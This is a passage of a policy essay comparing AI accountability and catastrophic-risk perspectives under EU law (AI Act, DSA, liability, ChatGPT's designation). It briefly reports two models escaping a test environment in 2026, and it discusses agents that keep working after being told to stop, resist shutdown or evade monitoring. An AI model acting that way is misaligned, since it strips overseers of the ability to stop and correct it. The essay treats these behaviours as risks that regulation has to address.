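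An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a major attack on the power supply, and that one such attack in 10,000 leads to permanent collapse when institutions are healthy, but one in 100 does when they are badly weakened. Weakening the institutions then raises the yearly risk of collapse from one in 500,000 to one in 5,000, even though attacks are no more common. Better cybersecurity that prevented half the attacks would halve that higher risk, while restoring the institutions would reduce it by 99 percent.

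If the real numbers were close to these, someone who cared only about extinction would have good reason to support groups that defend courts, elections and a free press. But no one has measured how much a weakened democracy raises the chance that a disaster becomes permanent.

AlgorithmWatch's position paper, by Loi and colleagues, contains a similar chain, from human rights violations to democratic erosion, failed coordination and an inability to deal with threats to humanity's survival. The two differ in several ways:

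| | Kasirzadeh | AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Several kinds of AI harm, including job losses and cyberattacks | Violations of human rights |
| Shape | Many harms that reinforce each other | One line of causes |
| Final blow | A shock, in the example an AI-driven cyberattack | Any existential threat that people fail to address |
| Purpose | To bring research on both kinds of risk together | To show what longtermist calculations may leave out |

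AlgorithmWatch's version requires less of AI, since the final threat could be a pandemic or a nuclear war. But its single chain fails if any link does. Kasirzadeh's version can still hold if one link fails because harm has other routes, although that also makes it harder to refute.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic also showed that most societies could recover from a global shock. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as realistic and wants better monitoring. That is a sensible research programme, but the world's complexity does not make the theory more likely to be true.

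Researchers could test parts of both accounts. They could compare families caught in the Dutch childcare benefits affair with similar families who were not, to see whether the victims became less willing to vote, trust officials or follow public health advice. They could also examine whether countries whose courts and media had weakened handled the next emergency worse. In ecology and climate science, systems approaching a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances. If towns or public services took longer to recover from each successive cyberattack of similar size, that would support Kasirzadeh's fourth step.

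Some evidence points the other way. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare affair, and a court struck down the SyRI welfare system. In both cases Dutch institutions corrected themselves, which a weakened society would stop doing under both accounts. Two cases in one wealthy democracy cannot show that correction will always work, but a fair test would have to count such successes as well as the failures.

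Even strong evidence would only partly reconcile the two communities. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. A hiring tool that shortlists slightly fewer applicants with Turkish names may never threaten civilisation, but the applicants it wrongly passes over would still deserve redress. Accountability groups would weaken the case for that redress if they accepted that a harm matters only as a step towards collapse.

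Kasirzadeh recommends that governments combine central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. The AI Act's division of work between the AI Office and national authorities looks roughly like this. Sharing findings is the harder part, because someone must notice when problems in welfare, elections and cybersecurity begin to make each other worse.

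### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, approaches the divide through system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in software-based systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws especially on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. It responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio.

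In this tradition, a model can be reliable but cannot be safe by itself, because safety depends on how the model, its users, their instructions and the surrounding organisation work together. A very accurate face recognition system can do great harm if the police use it to persecute a minority. Conversely, weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive updates and know how to react to sudden changes.

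Dobbe also rejects the report's description of malfunctions as a source of "unintended" harm. Once a developer knows that a model makes a kind of mistake, the harm is foreseeable, and the developer should not leave ordinary users to catch the mistake. AlgorithmWatch took a similar position on the responsibility of a system's creators in its founding manifesto.

Applying Dobbe's approach to the draft Code of Practice would have meant considering technical and organisational measures together instead of giving them to separate working groups. It would also have meant asking whether some safety-critical jobs should use a general-purpose model at all. A benefits office, for example, might do better with a simple program whose rules its staff understand.

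Dobbe goes too far in concluding that nobody can say anything about safety without knowing the context. A model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any product. But system safety is more useful for analysing loss of control than one might expect. When two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, the models' behaviour was only part of the failure. An investigator would also ask who gave them a route to the internet, what the monitoring system recorded and who had the authority to stop the test. These are much the same questions that an accountability researcher would ask a benefits office.

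Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reached a compatible conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They found much safety work on practical problems with current systems, such as how easily models can be tricked. They argue that equating AI safety with preventing extinction excludes people who care about safety for other reasons, and leads those who doubt the extinction argument to resist safety measures altogether. A broader definition would make the field more welcoming but would not by itself make specialists work together, and Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study suggests that they seldom do.

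### Five instruments both sides could use

With outside evaluation, neither community has to trust a company's own tests, but the two want different evaluators. An evaluator testing whether a model can help with weapons needs access before release, often without the model's usual safeguards, and must keep the results secret. An evaluator testing for discrimination needs to know how people use the finished product and which groups they belong to, and should publish the results.

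The Code of Practice allows a provider to skip outside evaluation when a model is similar to one already found safe. A new model could be no better than the old one at designing pathogens and still treat job applicants differently, so "similar" should mean similar with respect to the risk in question.

**Incident reports** help a regulator find what tests missed. In July 2026 the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, as Brando Benifei complained. People worried about catastrophe need reports of near misses, including those inside a laboratory where nobody was hurt. Discrimination is harder to report because a single rejected application does not look like an incident. A useful system would therefore let companies report single events, and let applicants, trade unions and equality bodies submit complaints that officials could combine to look for patterns.

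**Whistleblower protection** is probably the easiest to agree on, because the same employee might know that a company has hidden a dangerous test result and ignored evidence of bias. FLI asked for such protection in 2022. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. These rules are less helpful to an engineer who sees a new danger that breaks no rule, the case that most worries the catastrophic risk side. The accountability side has more to gain from protecting people outside the laboratories, such as a caseworker who notices that a fraud-scoring system keeps flagging innocent parents.

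The two accounts disagree more about **public documentation**. Accountability groups want to publish as much as possible, since a rejected applicant cannot challenge a model she knows nothing about. People who worry about weapons have reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how a tester obtained instructions for a pathogen would help an attacker. Regulators could require companies to publish which risks they tested for, who did the testing and whether the model passed, and to give the dangerous details only to the AI Office. Companies would then be tempted to classify embarrassing results as dangerous, so an official would have to check what they withheld from the public.

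Liability gives victims compensation and developers a reason to be careful. The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 treats software as a product and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone does not qualify. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove but abandoned it in 2025. The accountability side most needs access to evidence and a way for many people with small losses to sue together.

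Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth €50 billion creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost €1 trillion, the expected damage is €10 billion, but the developer expects to lose only €500 million. It therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap for large disasters. Nobody could collect compensation after human extinction, so liability cannot replace checks before release for that danger.

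### ChatGPT under two laws

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first generative AI service to face the law's strictest rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI must comply from January 2027. The models behind ChatGPT remain subject to the AI Act, so the Commission will supervise the product under both laws.

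ChatGPT's designation as a search engine partly closed a gap in the DSA. In April, Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) had pointed out that the DSA let the Commission act against the social network X over illegal content made by its built-in chatbot, Grok, but not necessarily against Grok itself. However, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational function. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability.

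In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine.

The boundary could matter a great deal to a user. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for jobs that suit her qualifications, and it recommends lower-paid ones than it would to a man. She would probably not know whether it had searched the web for vacancies or answered from what the model had learned in training. If it had searched the web, OpenAI would have to consider this kind of bias in its DSA risk assessment. If it had not, the DSA might not apply, and under the Code of Practice OpenAI could decide that the bias was not a systemic risk.

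The DSA gives the accountability side several things that the AI Act's rules for models lack. Its list of systemic risks, as summarised by Digital Policy Alert, includes fundamental rights, elections, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. Companies publish their risk assessments and outside auditors' reports. Tech Policy Press adds that researchers at non-profits will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, and that OpenAI must keep a public archive of its advertisements. AlgorithmWatch had no comparable right to data in 2021, when it ended a study of Instagram's newsfeed after legal threats from Facebook, the app's owner.

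AlgorithmWatch had already seen the DSA's potential for language models. In April 2025, Marsh (2025), in *Risks come not just from technology*, described the group's concerns about these models in a submission for the first European report on systemic risks under the DSA. Watolla (2026), in *A critical examination of the European Board’s first report*, found that report largely a descriptive compilation that failed to deliver the approach to risk the law had promised. Even a long list of risks will protect few people if officials only collect what companies send them.

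The DSA is much weaker on loss of control. As *AI Act and DSA* explains, the DSA covers risks from how a service operates, while the AI Act covers risks from what a model can do and how it spreads through other products. A model with goals its makers did not intend might therefore not be fully assessed under the DSA. Where the two laws overlap, unclear wording in both may lead companies to carry out expensive assessments twice.

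The AI Act tries to limit this duplication. Under Recital 118, the provider of a model that is part of a very large search engine should be presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties through its DSA assessment, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Applying this exception requires deciding which risks the DSA leaves uncovered.

Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a Berlin think tank, proposed a shared risk matrix in 2026. Such a table enters each risk once and sets the requirements of both laws beside it. For ChatGPT, two of its rows might look like this:

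| Risk | AI Act | DSA | Test of the model | Evidence from the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: women receive worse job recommendations than equally qualified men | OpenAI must consider it, and assess it fully if it is systemic | OpenAI must assess it as a risk to fundamental rights in search | Pairs of questions that differ only in the user's sex | Which vacancies real users saw, and their complaints |
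| Loss of control: an AI agent continues a task after its user tells it to stop | Full assessment compulsory | No category of its own, though public security may cover some effects | Staged tests of whether the model resists shutdown or evades monitoring | Which tools the agent could use, and how quickly staff stopped it |

The discrimination row would make it harder for OpenAI to tell each group of officials that the other law covers the problem. If DSA data showed that women were receiving worse recommendations, the AI Office could use that data to challenge a claim that the model's bias was insignificant. In the loss-of-control row, officials would see from the nearly empty DSA cell that they could not rely on the DSA assessment and had to apply the AI Act in full.

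A matrix also has limits. OpenAI would supply most of the entries, since under both laws companies assess their own risks while the Commission supervises them. *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2026) examines the constitutional limits of this arrangement. The matrix would also need another column for redress, because neither row covers how the woman can find out that she was treated unfairly or what she can do about it.

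### What remains in conflict

Sharing instruments saves money but does not remove the need to choose between tests. Suppose secure access to a model costs an evaluator €400,000, and thorough tests for help with weapons and for discrimination cost another €600,000 each. Two separate evaluations would cost €2 million and a joint one €1.6 million, so an authority with €1 million could still afford only one of the tests. The AI Office's small safety unit has to make this choice about staff as well as money, because a specialist in cyberattacks cannot easily replace a specialist in discrimination law.

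The two sides would also accept different evidence. A statistician can establish that a hiring tool disadvantages a group by examining thousands of real applications. Equivalent evidence of a permanent loss of control would come too late to prevent it, so regulators have to rely on staged tests, near misses and argument. But if any plausible scenario counted as sufficient evidence, officials could restrict almost anything.

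One compromise is to require stronger evidence for stricter measures. Officials could delay a release for a month because of a worrying test result, but would need much more evidence to ban it permanently. The two communities could agree on that principle and still disagree about most cases, because someone who expects a catastrophe would consider a delay a small burden, while someone who doesn't may consider it a waste of scarce staff.

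The two accounts conflict most deeply over what a government or company may do to some people to protect many others. For example, a chatbot with 10 million users might have a filter to detect anyone planning a biological attack. If 20 users are planning one, the filter might find 18 of them but also wrongly flag one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 10,000 people, many of them students, doctors and researchers. If the company then closed every flagged account and reported the owners to the police, more than 99 percent of the people it reported would be innocent.

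Someone who compares expected deaths may find this decision easy, because a single attack could kill far more than 10,000 people. AlgorithmWatch would see the filter as another automated system that, like a fraud score, flags people as suspects without telling them why, and perhaps flags speakers of some languages more often than others.

Careful design removes part of the problem. The company could refuse to answer dangerous questions instead of reporting the people who ask them, have a trained person review each serious case, and test whether the filter's mistakes fall mainly on one group. These measures would spare most innocent users and might stop nearly as many attackers.

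They do not settle what to do about the right to an explanation. A student can challenge a false accusation only if she learns what triggered it, but the same information would help an attacker avoid the filter. European law allows governments to restrict many rights when this is necessary and proportionate, so judges could look for a balance, for instance by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence on the student's behalf. But someone who thinks everyone is owed a fair hearing, however many lives are at stake, will draw the line in a different place from someone who would give up that hearing to prevent enough deaths.
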